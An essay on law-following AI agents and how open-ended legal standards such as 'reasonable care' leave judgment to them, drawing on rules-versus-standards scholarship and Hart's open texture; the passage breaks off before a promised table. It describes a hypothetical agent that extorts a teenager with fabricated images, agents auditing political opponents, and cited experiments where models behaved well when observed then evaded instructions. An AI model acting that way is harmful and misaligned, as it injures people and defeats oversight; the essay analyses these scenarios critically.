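# Rules, Standards and Open Texture: How Much Judgment the Law Leaves to AI Agents

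## Law-following AI agents and the objection from open-ended law

Law-following AI is a proposal to build AI agents that serve the people they work for but refuse to break the law on their behalf. AI agents are AI systems that pursue goals by taking actions. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues give the fullest statement of the proposal in *Law-Following AI*, a 2025 article in the *Fordham Law Review*. They write as lawyers but place the idea within AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems keep to constraints that people set. One difficulty for the proposal is that legal systems contain open-ended prohibitions as well as precise ones. The open-ended ones forbid conduct that is unreasonable, unfair or in bad faith, and deciding what conduct they cover takes judgment.

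### Agents and principals

An AI agent acts with little step-by-step direction. While a chatbot might draft a letter to a landlord, an agent can find the flat, write to the landlord and pay the deposit. Coding agents already work this way. Anthropic's Claude Code can edit files, run commands and make network requests, though it may need approval first, according to *Acting with AI* (2026), a paper on liability for agents. Other agents run on a schedule across several channels, and a single permission prompt at setup does little to control them once they have been working for a while. The paper mentions personal agents that allegedly committed their users to major sponsorship payments.

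O'Keefe and colleagues describe a stronger system, one that can do any computer-based task as well as a human expert, though they think legislators would need a less demanding definition.

An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for, such as a tenant who sends an agent to find a flat. The term comes from agency law, which governs employees, brokers and others who act for someone else. Lawyers have not yet worked out how far that law applies to AI agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports that banks have begun to block outside agents from customer accounts. It quotes a former head of AI at Morgan Stanley, who says this is because the industry has no agreed way to verify an agent, establish what the customer authorised, or decide who is liable when something goes wrong.

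### Intent alignment, value alignment and value loading

An agent has intent alignment when it is trying to do what its principal wants. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, defined the term in roughly those words on the podcast AXRP (2021). If a traveller asks for the cheapest flight to Rome, an intent-aligned agent looks for that flight and does not favour an airline that pays its developer a commission. It may still book the wrong date by mistake, because the definition concerns only what the agent is trying to do.

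Christiano's definition doesn't require the principal's aims to be decent or legal. O'Keefe and colleagues use the name "AI henchmen" for loyal agents that will break the law whenever doing so serves their principal. A henchman may obey the law most of the time, since fines and lawsuits cost its principal money, and they compare it to a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit. In one of their invented scenarios, an agent in an online chat group for cryptocurrency investors notices a sixteen-year-old showing off his gains. It traces his real name through data brokers, fabricates compromising images of him, and threatens to send them to hundreds of people he knows unless he hands over most of his holdings. He pays $90,000. The agent is well aligned by Christiano's definition, because its principals are a gang of criminals who wanted exactly this.

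One answer to that problem is value alignment, which means that the agent keeps to moral constraints its principal cannot override. A value-aligned agent might refuse to write a cruel but lawful message to a grieving family, even if its principal insisted. In practice, the company that develops the agent usually chooses the constraints.

Choosing values for an AI system is half of what researchers call value loading, and getting the system to act on them is the other half. For example, a company does some value loading when it decides that its agent must never deceive customers and then trains the agent until it stops deceiving them. *A Roadmap for the Value-Loading Problem* (Hoang, 2018) describes the problem as robustly encoding moral values into an agent that interacts with a complex environment. Eliezer Yudkowsky had already credited the term to the philosopher Nick Bostrom in Edge's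 *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015).

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) attributed much of the difficulty to programming. Computer languages have no built-in term for "happiness", so a programmer who wanted a machine to promote happiness would have to define it all the way down to mathematical operators and memory addresses. Language models have removed a good part of that obstacle because they learn to use words like "happiness" and "reasonable" from human text. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) make this point about the fuzzy vocabulary of law in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*. But a model's ability to use these words competently does not determine which values it should act on, and its developers still have to make it act on them reliably.

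### The proposal

O'Keefe and colleagues want agents that stay loyal to their principals, subject to a side constraint of obeying the law. A side constraint limits the means an agent may use, whatever its goal. O'Keefe first sketched the idea in a 2022 forum post, *Law Following AI 1 Sequence Introduction and Structure*. In his example, an agent moving a box does not knock over a vase in its path, because breaking the vase would violate its owner's rights. This holds even if the principal never mentioned the vase and does not care about it.

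The constraint covers a chosen set of laws. O'Keefe and colleagues include the central parts of criminal and constitutional law, and basic tort law, which covers civil wrongs for which a victim can sue. They are unsure what else to include, and they observe that it matters far more for an agent to refrain from murder than from jaywalking. They do not demand perfect obedience, because it is often hard to predict how a law will apply, and an agent that refused every action with any legal risk would be of little use.

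O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan's case is strongest for governments. A human official has personal reasons to refuse an illegal order, including the risk of prison and disgrace, which an AI agent does not face. Immunity doctrines also block many lawsuits against the state and its officers. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan imagine AI agents at the US tax authority that select the president's opponents for audits and leave no record of a decision to do so. They propose that Congress fund government agents only if the government first shows, by a specified test, that the agents follow the law. They make no comparable demand of private principals, because police and civil courts can already do much of the enforcement.

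Placing legal duties on AI agents would require a change in legal doctrine, since the law currently places duties on persons and AI agents are not persons. O'Keefe and colleagues would make them "legal actors", which bear legal duties but don't necessarily hold rights.

Earlier writers on machine compliance mostly assumed that engineers would translate a small number of laws into computer code. That approach could not have handled open-ended law, because nobody knows how to write "reasonable care" as a formal rule. O'Keefe and colleagues drop the translation step. Current models can read statutes and judgments in ordinary language, so developers can train an agent to follow the law as it stands. This makes the proposal much more ambitious than earlier ones, and it also means that an agent trained to follow tort law has to follow the vague parts too.

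Some developers already ask for legal compliance in general terms. OpenAI's specification for its models requires them to comply with applicable laws, according to *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), a survey paper to which O'Keefe contributed.

### Why law and not ethics

O'Keefe and colleagues think that if intent alignment is too weak, law is a better place for developers to look first than morality. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, reduce the reasons to four: legitimacy, authoritativeness, precision and resolvability.

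The argument from legitimacy starts with an incident from early 2024. Google had adjusted its Gemini image generator to show a wider range of people, and it produced racially diverse German soldiers from 1943 and refused to draw a white couple while drawing couples of other races. Critics concluded that Google's staff were pressing their politics on everyone else. O'Keefe and colleagues don't accept everything the critics said, but they agree that AI developers are a narrow slice of humanity and that people of any political persuasion should worry about developers choosing contested values for the rest. By contrast, elected legislatures make statutes, and independent courts review them. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, objects that laws lag behind social change and can embody the biases of dominant groups. That is true, and O'Keefe and colleagues concede that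 the law's moral legitimacy is imperfect. But they are comparing the law with developers' own choices, and a biased statute may still have more legitimate authority over people than a company's training document.

The comparison is harder to defend when the law is open-ended. A legislature that forbids "unfair" sales practices has not voted on whether a particular website's countdown timer is unfair. If an agent has to decide that on its own, the legislature's authority covers only part of the decision.

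The second advantage is that two lawyers who disagree about a case will still consult the same constitution, statutes, regulations and judgments, while two moral philosophers may not share a single authoritative text. This advantage holds fairly well for open-ended law, because courts have decided many cases about reasonable care and those decisions are also law.

Precision is the weakest of the advantages claimed for law over ethics. O'Keefe and colleagues say that legal rules tend to be much clearer than ethical maxims, and a speed limit of 45 miles per hour is clearer than "do not endanger others". But a duty to drive with reasonable care is not obviously clearer than that maxim, and the workshop report itself describes reasonableness standards as pervasive in the law. Kolt and colleagues reply that every set of instructions in natural language is ambiguous, including the documents AI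 companies write for their own models. OpenAI's guidance on a principle like "uphold fairness", they note, consists of a few pithy scenarios, whereas a legal system would have precedents and settled methods of interpretation. This seems right to a degree as a comparison between two imperfect options, but it doesn't show that an agent could follow either the law or a company's guidance without exercising judgment.

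The last advantage of law over ethics is that it has courts, which can settle disputes about what a statute means. But as O'Keefe wrote in his 2022 post, a definitive answer about "reasonableness" comes only after the event, in a particular dispute, and the agent has to act before then. A commenter on the post asked why, given a functioning arbitration process, we shouldn't just tell the AI "don't do bad things" and leave everything to the arbitrators. O'Keefe probably gave the best answer in his reply to another commenter, who had compared the proposal to Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. He said that real law has a far richer record of interpretation and application. If that is the best answer, then wherever the wording is open-ended, the case for law over ethics depends heavily on that record and on how far past decisions actually guide the next one.

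The proposal's defenders claim that law can constrain an agent more than its principal's wishes do, and with better authority than values the developer chooses. They do not want law to replace morality. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan think some value alignment is probably desirable, and Kolt and colleagues call legal compliance a "lower bound" for safe and ethical AI.

### The objection

Suppose the law requires people to act reasonably, and a developer builds an agent to obey it. The agent must then decide what is reasonable in each case. Somebody shaped how it decides by choosing training examples, writing instructions or rating its outputs, whether or not they thought of this as choosing values. So the developer seems to be doing value loading after all, even if the stated aim is legal compliance.

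Hernandez Delgado argues similarly that an agent that follows only the letter of the law will look for loopholes, while one that follows its spirit must work out the purpose behind each rule, which "collapses back into value alignment". That argument applies to any law, including a precisely worded one. The objection from open-ended law applies to fewer laws but is harder to avoid, because a duty to be reasonable has hardly any literal content for an agent to follow.

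O'Keefe and colleagues have conceded some of this. In a footnote to the Fordham article, they accept that law-following agents will need "descriptive ethical reasoning" to understand what the law requires, which presumably means working out what a community regards as right without taking a position on whether it is right. They go further in the workshop report, writing that law-following "requires explicit design decisions about legal interpretation and values". The dispute is over whether those decisions amount to giving the agent values of its own.

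The objection from open-ended law would remain even if training worked perfectly, so whether developers can get models to follow any constraint reliably is a separate question. Hernandez Delgado doubts that they currently can, citing experiments in which models behaved well under observation and then worked around their instructions. If that doubt is correct, it counts against value alignment as much as against law-following.

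How much the objection matters depends partly on what applying a word like "reasonable" involves. If it involves predicting what a court would decide, or reporting what careful people usually do, an agent might manage it without any moral view of its own. If it involves judging what is justified, that looks much harder. It also matters how common such words are. The proposal lets its designers choose which laws an agent must follow, so they could leave out a few vague provisions without losing much, but they could not do the same if open-ended terms appear throughout regulation and criminal law. A third factor is how far precedent, official guidance and safe harbors (provisions that list specific conduct as sufficient for compliance) narrow the terms before an agent has to apply them. The last is how well agents apply what remains. If an agent's judgments of reasonable care closely matched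 those of ordinary jurors, it would still have got them from somewhere, but its developer would have a much better reply to the charge of having imposed private values on the public.

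## What distinguishes a rule from a standard

Lawyers call a speed limit of 45 miles per hour a rule and a duty to drive with reasonable care a standard. Most people can easily sort further examples after hearing those two, but legal scholars have never agreed on a definition. Some define the difference by when the law gets its content, others by what the person applying it has to do. The choice of definition affects how serious the objection from open-ended law looks.

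### Timing and judgment

The legal economist Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguished the two by when the law gets its content. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, but a court decides most of a standard's content afterwards, when it has to judge whether something a person did was legal. A legislature that sets a speed limit of 45 has decided how fast is too fast before anyone drives. If it requires a "reasonable" speed instead, a judge or jury decides that later, for one driver on one road.

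According to Sullivan (1992), in *The Justices of Rules and Standards*, a rule binds the decision-maker to a fixed response once certain facts are present, while a standard requires the decision-maker to consult the principle behind the law. Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, makes the same distinction and illustrates it with speed limits. Under a limit of 65, anyone who drives faster has broken the law, and nothing else about the journey matters. Under a law against driving faster than is reasonable, a court has to examine the driving conditions and then decide whether the speed was reasonable in those conditions.

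*Rules and Standards* (Schlag, 1985) divides each legal norm into a trigger and a response. A typical rule has a factual trigger and a fixed response, such as a $100 fine for anyone who drives faster than 65. A typical standard has an evaluative trigger and an adjustable response, such as a suitable penalty for anyone who drives unreasonably. Other combinations are possible. For example, a judge might have wide freedom over the sentence for an offence with a purely factual definition.

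A more recent account defines a standard by the abilities needed to apply it. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, quote the legal scholar Benjamin Zipursky, who calls a provision a standard when applying it takes a relatively broad set of capacities for judgment, usually including reasoning about purposes. Their own example is a grocery shop with a spill on the floor. If the law gave the shop three minutes to clean up, anyone with a watch could tell whether the shop had complied. The law actually requires reasonable care, so a juror has to think about what the duty is for and what the shop could have done.

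Laws that get their content after people act usually take judgment to apply, but some do not. Suppose a statute limits how much of a chemical factories may emit during a year, and the regulator announces the limit the following January. The law gets its main content after the factories have acted, so by Kaplow's test it is close to a standard. Yet applying it only requires comparing two numbers. An AI agent running one of the factories would have to forecast the limit until January, but nobody would accuse its developer of having chosen its values. The objection from open-ended law therefore depends on defining rules and standards by how much judgment they require. Kaplow's definition is more useful for comparing their costs.

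Clermont (2020), in *Rules, Standards, and Such*, thinks timing is the wrong test, because judges also add content to rules after the event, and some laws that look settled in advance leave the judge nearly free. His example is the test for whether an American state's courts have power over an outsider in a particular lawsuit. Although it looks like a two-item checklist, the judge must decide whether the outsider's acts were closely enough related to the claim and whether they were substantial enough. Clermont calls this "about as subjective as provisions come".

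### A scale

If rules and standards differ in how much judgment they require, the difference is one of degree. Clermont shows that the rules of procedure for US federal courts cover the whole range. Anyone who is at least 18 and not a party to the case may serve the papers that start a lawsuit, and a clerk could check whether a person qualifies. The same rules require judges to disallow requests for evidence that are "unreasonably cumulative", and deciding which requests those are takes judgment.

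Korobkin describes how laws move along the scale between rules and standards. A law that gives mothers custody of young children after a divorce is a rule, and it remains one if the legislature adds an exception for mothers addicted to drugs. If judges keep inventing exceptions that nobody could have predicted, it becomes a standard, regardless of its wording. A standard can also become more like a rule. A duty to provide a "habitable" apartment is close to a pure standard, but once courts treat a lack of heating as an automatic breach, that part of the duty has become a rule.

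Lists of factors fall between rules and standards. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California*, the court refused to enforce clauses excusing a business from its own negligence if they violate public policy, and it named six characteristics that count towards finding a violation. The list gives more guidance than "public policy" alone, because a clause with none of the six is probably enforceable. Korobkin still classes the test as a standard because the court did not specify how much weight each characteristic has.

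Clermont would prefer a cleaner division between laws whose conditions take a yes-or-no answer and laws whose conditions require measuring something on a scale. That might well be better for people who draft laws. But for an agent that has to obey existing laws, the vaguer question of how much judgment a provision leaves to the agent seems to be the right one, even though the answer is usually a matter of degree.

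### Over-inclusion and under-inclusion

Rules tend to fit their purposes imperfectly. A rule is over-inclusive when it forbids conduct that its purpose gives no reason to forbid, and under-inclusive when it permits conduct that its purpose gives good reason to forbid. A 65 mph speed limit meant for safety forbids an alert driver from driving at 75 on an empty, dry, straight road, but permits a tired driver to drive at 60 in fog. A court applying a standard of reasonable speed could let the alert driver go and punish the tired one, if it judged both cases well.

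People can also exploit a rule's under-inclusion. Clermont cites a talk in which Anthony Casey observed that people who know exactly what a law says are better equipped to find its loopholes. A loyal AI agent with no commitment to the law could presumably search for them much faster than a human lawyer.

Lawmakers can reduce both defects by making a rule more detailed, with one limit for rain and another for darkness. Kaplow extended this idea to a rule that lists the result a given standard would produce in every possible case. Such a rule would fit its purpose exactly as well as the standard does, so over-inclusion and under-inclusion come from the simplicity of rules, and only indirectly from their being rules. The trade-off persists because nobody could write such a list in practice.

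### Montana's speed law

In 1995 Montana returned to a speed law with no numerical limit, which it had used from 1955 until a national limit of 55 miles per hour took effect in 1974, according to the local radio station KMPT's *Farewell to the Man Who Gave Montana a Speed Limit*. The statute required a "reasonable and proper" speed, though people knew it as the "reasonable and prudent" law. Drivers had to take account of traffic, brakes, the weight of the vehicle, the slope, width and surface of the road, and the view ahead.

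The Montana Supreme Court struck down the law in *State of Montana v. Rudy Stanko* (1998). In March 1996, a patrolman followed Stanko for about eight miles at a steady 85 miles per hour and gave him a ticket. The day was clear, the road was dry and nearly empty, and Stanko's Camaro was almost new. But the road was narrow and hilly, with curves, no shoulders and occasional frost bumps. The patrolman thought 85 was unsafe there but gave no opinion on what speed would have been safe. Two juries convicted Stanko.

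On appeal, the justices of the Montana Supreme Court asked the state's Attorney General what speed would have been lawful on that stretch, and he could not give a number. One justice then asked how fast someone could drive a new car on an interstate, on a clear day with light traffic, and be sure of obeying the law. The Attorney General said it depended on the place, the officer's discretion and the driver's own judgment. About 190 officers were patrolling the state's roads, and they had no guidelines on exactly when a speed became illegal.

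The Montana Supreme Court struck down the speed provision by four votes to three as too vague for a criminal law. The majority held that ordinary people could not tell what the provision prohibited, and that it left police, judges and juries to make policy case by case. The list of factors did not make it clear enough, because the legislature had not said how to weigh them against each other.

The dissenting justices had a fair point. Chief Justice Turnage observed that other drivers had apparently understood the law for 43 years. Justice Regnier thought that 85 mph was plainly unreasonable on a road where farm vehicles might appear beyond the crest of a hill, and that Stanko was therefore in no position to complain about borderline cases. A standard can have clear cases at both ends even if nobody can say where the line between them falls. But neither justice answered the majority's question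 of how a driver is supposed to know where that line is before the police stop him.

The majority also said that finding a reasonable speed would require calculating sight and stopping distances, which is normally a job for highway engineers. An AI agent driving the car could probably do that calculation, but it would still need a figure for how much risk of hitting a hay truck the law allowed, which engineering can't provide.

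The decision is narrow because it rests on Montana's constitution and covers only punishment for speed. The court said the state could still prosecute reckless and careless driving. A legislature can easily set a numerical limit on speed, but not on carelessness.

Montana's legislature adopted numerical limits the following year but kept a standard too. Under the Montana Code Annotated's *Speed restrictions* (2023), the limit is 80 mph on interstates outside the larger urban areas, 70 by day and 65 by night on most other public highways, and 25 in urban districts. The section defines "daytime" to the half hour. Within those limits, a driver must still slow to whatever speed is reasonable and prudent in the conditions. So the rule sets the maximum speed, and the standard in the same provision can require a lower one. The answer to the justice's question about the interstate is now 80 mph,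 unless a "special hazard", which the section doesn't define, requires less.

### Holmes, Cardozo and the railway crossing

The law on railway crossings moved in the opposite direction, from a standard to a rule and back again. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Baltimore & Ohio Railroad v. Goodman* (1927), the widow of a truck driver was suing the railway whose train had killed him. Nathan Goodman had slowed to five or six miles per hour before the crossing, but a building beside the line hid the train, which was doing at least 60. A jury found for his widow. The Supreme Court reversed. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that a driver who cannot otherwise be sure that no train is near must stop and get out of the vehicle. He accepted that juries usually decide what due care requires, but thought that when a standard of conduct is clear, courts should lay it down "once for all". (By "standard"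 he meant what scholars now call a rule.)

Seven years later the U.S. Supreme Court heard *Pokora v. Wabash Railway* (1934). John Pokora, an ice dealer in Springfield, Illinois, came to a crossing where a row of box cars blocked his view. He stopped, looked and listened, heard no bell or whistle, and drove on. A passenger train hit him. The lower courts threw out his claim because of Holmes's opinion.

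Justice Benjamin Cardozo, writing for the court, explained why getting out to look is unusual, often useless and occasionally dangerous. A train at thirty miles per hour covers a quarter of a mile in thirty seconds, so it can appear while the driver is walking back to the truck. Pokora also had no good place to leave the truck. The box cars might have rolled into it if he had left it on the side track, and if he had left it near the kerb, he would have had to walk so far that what he saw could be out of date by the time he returned. Cardozo sent the question of reasonable caution back to a jury.

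Cardozo rejected the duty to get out of the vehicle as a general rule. He declined to decide whether drivers always have to stop, and he agreed that Goodman's widow should have lost, because Goodman had eighteen feet in which the train was plainly visible. Lawyers therefore slightly overstate the decision when they remember it as the end of Holmes's "stop, look and listen" rule.

That duty was over-inclusive because it condemned drivers who had done everything sensible. Cardozo explained that Holmes had no body of experience to build on. He thought courts could turn a standard into a rule when they drew the rule from what careful people already do, but should be cautious when they had to invent it. This seems right, and it helps explain why Montana's change worked better, since a legislature choosing speed limits can draw on decades of posted limits and accident records. The stakes also differed,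 because Stanko faced a criminal penalty, while Pokora stood to lose compensation if the law was too rigid.

By Kaplow's measure, the law in the crossing cases was a standard for Goodman, because Holmes supplied its content only after Goodman had died, and a rule for Pokora, who drove onto the tracks after the duty had been published. The definition by judgment classifies the duty less clearly. Getting out of a truck is a definite act, but the duty applied only to a driver who could not "be sure otherwise", and deciding that takes some judgment. In Schlag's terms, the duty had a fixed response but a rather soft trigger.

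### Kaplow's cost comparison

Kaplow's economic argument starts from who has to work out what the law requires. Lawmakers who write a rule have to research the subject and settle the details, but they do it once. A standard takes less work to write, but then each person who wants to comply has to predict what a court would decide, or pay a lawyer to predict it. So the case for a rule gets stronger as people do the regulated thing more often.

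Suppose, leaving out the cost of courts, that a rule costs $1,000,000 to write and $1 per act to follow, while a standard costs $100,000 to write and $10 per act to follow. The rule costs $900,000 more to write but saves $9 per act, so it becomes cheaper overall than the standard after 100,000 acts.

If AI legal advice cuts the cost per act by 90%, to 10 cents for the rule and $1 for the standard, the rule saves only 90 cents per act and the break-even point rises to 1,000,000 acts.

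| Cost of advice | Number of acts | Total cost of the rule | Total cost of the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10,000 | $1,010,000 | $200,000 |
| Original | 100,000 | $1,100,000 | $1,100,000 |
| Original | 500,000 | $1,500,000 | $5,100,000 |
| Ten times cheaper | 500,000 | $1,050,000 | $600,000 |
| Ten times cheaper | 1,000,000 | $1,100,000 | $1,100,000 |
| Ten times cheaper | 5,000,000 | $1,500,000 | $5,100,000 |

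Cheaper advice therefore favors standards, and more numerous acts favor rules. AI agents could bring both. At 500,000 acts, the cheaper advice makes the standard the better choice. But if agents then act ten times as often as people did, total costs return to their original levels and the rule is again the better choice. AI might also make rules cheaper to write. If both writing costs fell tenfold along with the cost of advice, the break-even point would return to 100,000. The model alone doesn't predict whether AI will favor rules or standards, because that depends on which of these quantities changes most.

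Including the courts in the comparison would favor rules. Korobkin notes that disputes under a rule are cheaper to decide, and that more of them should settle, because both sides can predict the result. Standards have the advantage when the acts they govern differ a great deal, because lawmakers would need many rules to replace one standard. They also have the advantage when the right answer changes over time. For example, a safety device that is too expensive to require this year may be worth its price next year, and a duty to install cost-justified devices would adjust without a new law.

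### Criticisms of the model

Standards do not always cost more to follow than rules. Korobkin imagines a manufacturer who wants to dump a by-product in a landfill near people's homes. If the law allows any disposal that is reasonable all things considered, the manufacturer may have to study the health risks, the neighborhood and the cost of the alternatives. If it allows whatever others in the business do, the manufacturer probably already knows what is allowed, and may find this standard easier to follow than a complicated rule. In the worked example, if the standard cost 50 cents per act to follow and the rule cost its original $1, the standard would be cheaper at any number of acts.

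Korobkin mainly objects that the economic analysis assumes rational people. He mentions self-serving bias and hindsight bias, and both seem likely to do more harm under a standard. Stanko testified that he felt he was driving safely, as most drivers in his position would. Jurors judge a driver's caution already knowing that the train came. The model also assumes that everyone knows what it costs to take care. But a company usually knows its own costs better than the regulator does, and under a standard it has a reason to exaggerate them.

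Cheap advice might also describe a slightly different law from the one that applies. Sheppard (2021) warned in *The Reasonableness Machine* that people who automate the test of the reasonably prudent person will be drawn to versions that are easy to compute, such as average conduct, even though he regards that as a fringe reading of the test. He was writing about translating the test into computer code, and he expected better technology to make mainstream readings practical again. Language models don't need that translation, but Kaplow's comparison would still favor a cheap adviser that replaced "reasonable" with "usual" without saying so, because it includes the price of advice but not its accuracy.

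Some objections to standards concern rights or fairness rather than cost. Korobkin acknowledges that economic analyses set aside arguments from rights and from political philosophy. The Montana justices asked whether the state could fairly punish somebody under the "reasonable and prudent" law, not whether the law cost less than a numerical speed limit. If the state could not, a favorable break-even point does not answer the objection.

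## Open texture: why even clear rules leave doubtful cases

A number makes a speed limit precise, but the rest of the provision consists of ordinary words. American traffic laws place many duties on the "driver" of a car, and for most of a century nobody had much trouble saying who that was. It became harder to say when companies built cars that steer themselves, with a passenger in the back seat or nobody inside. The legislators had chosen a reasonable word, since it worked for every car they knew about.

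Any general term may meet a case its makers did not settle, a possibility philosophers call open texture. It affects bright-line rules, such as numerical speed limits, as well as standards. A developer could therefore reduce the judgment an agent needs by having it follow only bright-line rules, but could not remove the need for judgment entirely.

### From Waismann to Hart

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the term "open texture" in "Verifiability", a 1945 symposium paper attacking verificationism, roughly the theory that a statement has meaning only if observation could verify it. Shapiro and Roberts, in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, quote his best-known example, an animal that seems to be a cat until it grows to a gigantic size. The ordinary use of "cat" doesn't settle what to call it. As Margalit summarizes the argument in *Open Texture*, no set of rules can fix how a word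 applies in all possible situations, because we cannot envisage them all. If so, even "there is a cat next door" is never conclusively verified.

The Oxford legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made a similar point about law in a Harvard lecture, published as Hart (1958), *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*. He argued that a general word in a legal rule must have a core of standard instances that nobody doubts, or people could not use rules to communicate. This core is surrounded by a penumbra of debatable cases, which share some features with the standard instances and lack others. Logic cannot settle the debatable cases because it only works out what follows once somebody has classified the object, so, in Hart's words, "someone must take the responsibility of deciding" whether the word applies.

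Hart adopted Waismann's phrase "open texture" in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, chapter VII of *The Concept of Law* (1961), and gave two reasons why lawmakers cannot avoid doubtful cases. The first is ignorance of fact, since they can't foresee every combination of circumstances. The second is indeterminacy of aim, since they haven't decided what they want in the cases they didn't foresee. Suppose a town council bans vehicles from a park to keep it quiet. The council has decided that quiet matters more than the convenience of motorists. Nobody asked whether quiet also matters more than a child's pleasure in an electric toy car, so the council hasn't decided that question.

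Brian Bix's *H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language* reports that Hart counted open texture as an advantage, since it allows people to interpret a rule reasonably in situations its authors could not have foreseen. If a council had decided in 1961 how to treat every future machine, it would have made most of those decisions without knowing what the machines would be like.

### Ambiguity, vagueness and evaluative terms

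Lawyers often call any unclear wording "vague", but there are several kinds of doubt, and they have different remedies.

An ambiguous expression has two or more separate meanings. In the English case *Raffles v Wichelhaus* (1864), a buyer agreed to take cotton arriving from Bombay on a ship called the *Peerless*. Two ships of that name sailed from Bombay, one in October and one in December. The name clearly applied to both ships, and stating the sailing month in the contract would have removed the doubt.

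A word is vague when it has no sharp boundary. "Night" is vague because the sky darkens gradually at dusk. Montana's legislature removed this vagueness from its speed limits by defining "daytime" to the half hour.

Evaluative terms call for a judgment about whether something is good, bad, fair or justified. The US Constitution, for example, forbids "excessive bail". Two judges might agree about a defendant's income, record and likelihood of fleeing, and still disagree about whether a given sum is excessive. A legislature could replace the word with a maximum figure, but it would then be making the evaluation itself.

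Open texture concerns cases that may not have arisen yet. Waismann described it as something like the "possibility of vagueness" and thought more accurate definitions could remove vagueness but not open texture. For example, a statute might define the driver as the person who operates the controls. If a manufacturer then sells a car without controls, it is unclear who, if anyone, is the driver.

Hanoch Ben-Yami's article *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* objects that Waismann did not properly separate questions about meaning from questions about knowledge. The distinction matters in law when, for example, a park officer cannot say whether some machine is a vehicle. The meaning of "vehicle" may leave the question open, or there may be an answer that the officer doesn't know. The later dispute over whether the law sometimes gives no answer is partly about which of these is true.

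A standard such as "reasonable speed" is evaluative, vague and open-textured. Lawmakers leave it open deliberately, as Hart noted, because they expect cases to vary too much for one rule. They write a bright-line rule to settle the matter, but some doubt remains. Montana's 80 mph limit is unclear in strange cases, whereas its "reasonable and prudent" standard left doubt even about an ordinary car on an ordinary road.

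### No vehicles in the park

Hart's example was a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. A family car is a core case, one the rule clearly covers. Driving it on the footpath would defeat the rule's purpose whether the council wanted quiet, clean air or safety.

A skateboard is harder to classify because it has wheels and carries a person, but has no engine and fits under one arm. It belongs with the roller skates, bicycles and toy cars that Hart listed as debatable. Hart imagined a judge who tries to settle such cases with a definition. The judge thinks of a standard vehicle, notices that it travels on land, can carry a person and propels itself, and then requires exactly those features in every context. This judge would have to ban an electric toy car and admit bicycles, and would also have to admit an ordinary skateboard but ban an electric one. That could be a sensible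 result if the council was worried about speed, but the judge would have reached it by luck, without considering the council's purpose.

A delivery robot, a knee-high box on wheels that carries groceries at walking pace, is a doubtful case. Hart's imaginary judge would allow it in the park because it cannot carry a person, but a judge who defined a vehicle as anything that transports people or goods would not. The purpose of the rule does not clearly settle the matter either. The robot is almost silent, but it might trip somebody, and although one a day would bother nobody, two hundred might make the park unpleasant. A council that wrote the rule in 1958 did not know that such machines would exist, so it never weighed quick deliveries against a pleasant walk. An AI agent choosing the robot's route has to decide whether to cut across the park before any court has considered the question.

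### Fuller's objection and Hart's answer

The Harvard law professor Lon Fuller replied to Hart in the same volume of the *Harvard Law Review*. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, Fuller (1958) imagined local patriots who want to mount a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park. Opponents who think it an eyesore invoke the ban on vehicles. Fuller asked whether the truck falls in the core or the penumbra.

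It is plainly a vehicle in ordinary speech, so Hart's account seems to put it in the core, yet it is far from clear that the rule should keep it out. *Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) explains that Fuller would have largely accepted Hart's penumbra but was challenging the idea that language by itself determines a core. On Fuller's view, the family car is an easy case because allowing it in would defeat any purpose the rule might plausibly have. We see this so quickly that we don't notice we have thought about purpose.

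Fuller's other example is probably better. A statute imposes a five-dollar fine for sleeping in a railway station. Police arrest a passenger who dozed off upright at 3 a.m. while waiting for a delayed train. They also arrest a man who has settled down for the night with a blanket and pillow but has not yet fallen asleep. He asked whether a judge who fined the man with the blanket and released the passenger would have failed in fidelity to law.

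Most people would probably release the passenger. Fining the man with the blanket is harder to defend, because he has not done what the criminal statute prohibits. Hart's lecture touched on a similar concern. In *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), the Supreme Court held that a law against taking stolen vehicles across state lines did not cover an aeroplane. Hart observed that a judge may read a criminal statute as an ordinary person would because this is fairer, and that doing so is itself a social policy.

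Hart anticipated the broader argument that, because judges decide doubtful cases by looking to purposes, those purposes must be part of the law. He preferred to say that laws are incomplete and that judges complete them in light of social aims. If judges could reconsider every case in that way, it would make no sense to say that rules control what courts decide.

He also denied that reasoning from purposes has to be moral reasoning. A poisoner whose victim survives may say "I ought to have given her a second dose", where "ought" refers only to the poisoner's aim. A judge under the Nazis could choose the sentence most likely to terrify the public, and the decision would be intelligent and purposive. This gives defenders of law-following AI some support, because an agent could work out which result serves a known purpose without sharing that purpose. It would still need some way to choose between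 competing purposes.

Hart later partly conceded the point about the truck. In the introduction to his *Essays in Jurisprudence and Philosophy* (1983), he accepted that a rule's obvious or agreed purpose can help fix its meaning, and can give a word a different meaning in the rule than it has elsewhere. This seems the better position, because it allows the memorial without making every case doubtful. But it only works where the purpose is obvious or agreed, and in the delivery robot's case it is neither.

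### Experiments on text and purpose

Hart and Fuller relied on their own intuitions about these cases. In *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park*, Struchiner, Hannikainen and Almeida (2020) instead asked people recruited through social media. In their first study, 272 volunteers read about a restaurant owner who banned dogs after one had annoyed the customers. Each volunteer judged four of eight possible violations. About 90% of those who judged a quiet dog that could easily be mistaken for a toy said it broke the rule. Only 27% said the same about a robot dog, although people rated it as much more of a nuisance. Opinion was almost evenly split on a guide dog, with 48% saying it broke the rule.

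The second study had 200 participants, about half with some legal training. It used four rules: no shoes in the house, no vehicles in the park, no sleeping at the station and no phones in class. The experimenters independently varied whether a person's conduct violated a rule's text and whether it violated the rule's purpose. The examples in this table use the shoe rule, which was meant to keep the floor clean.

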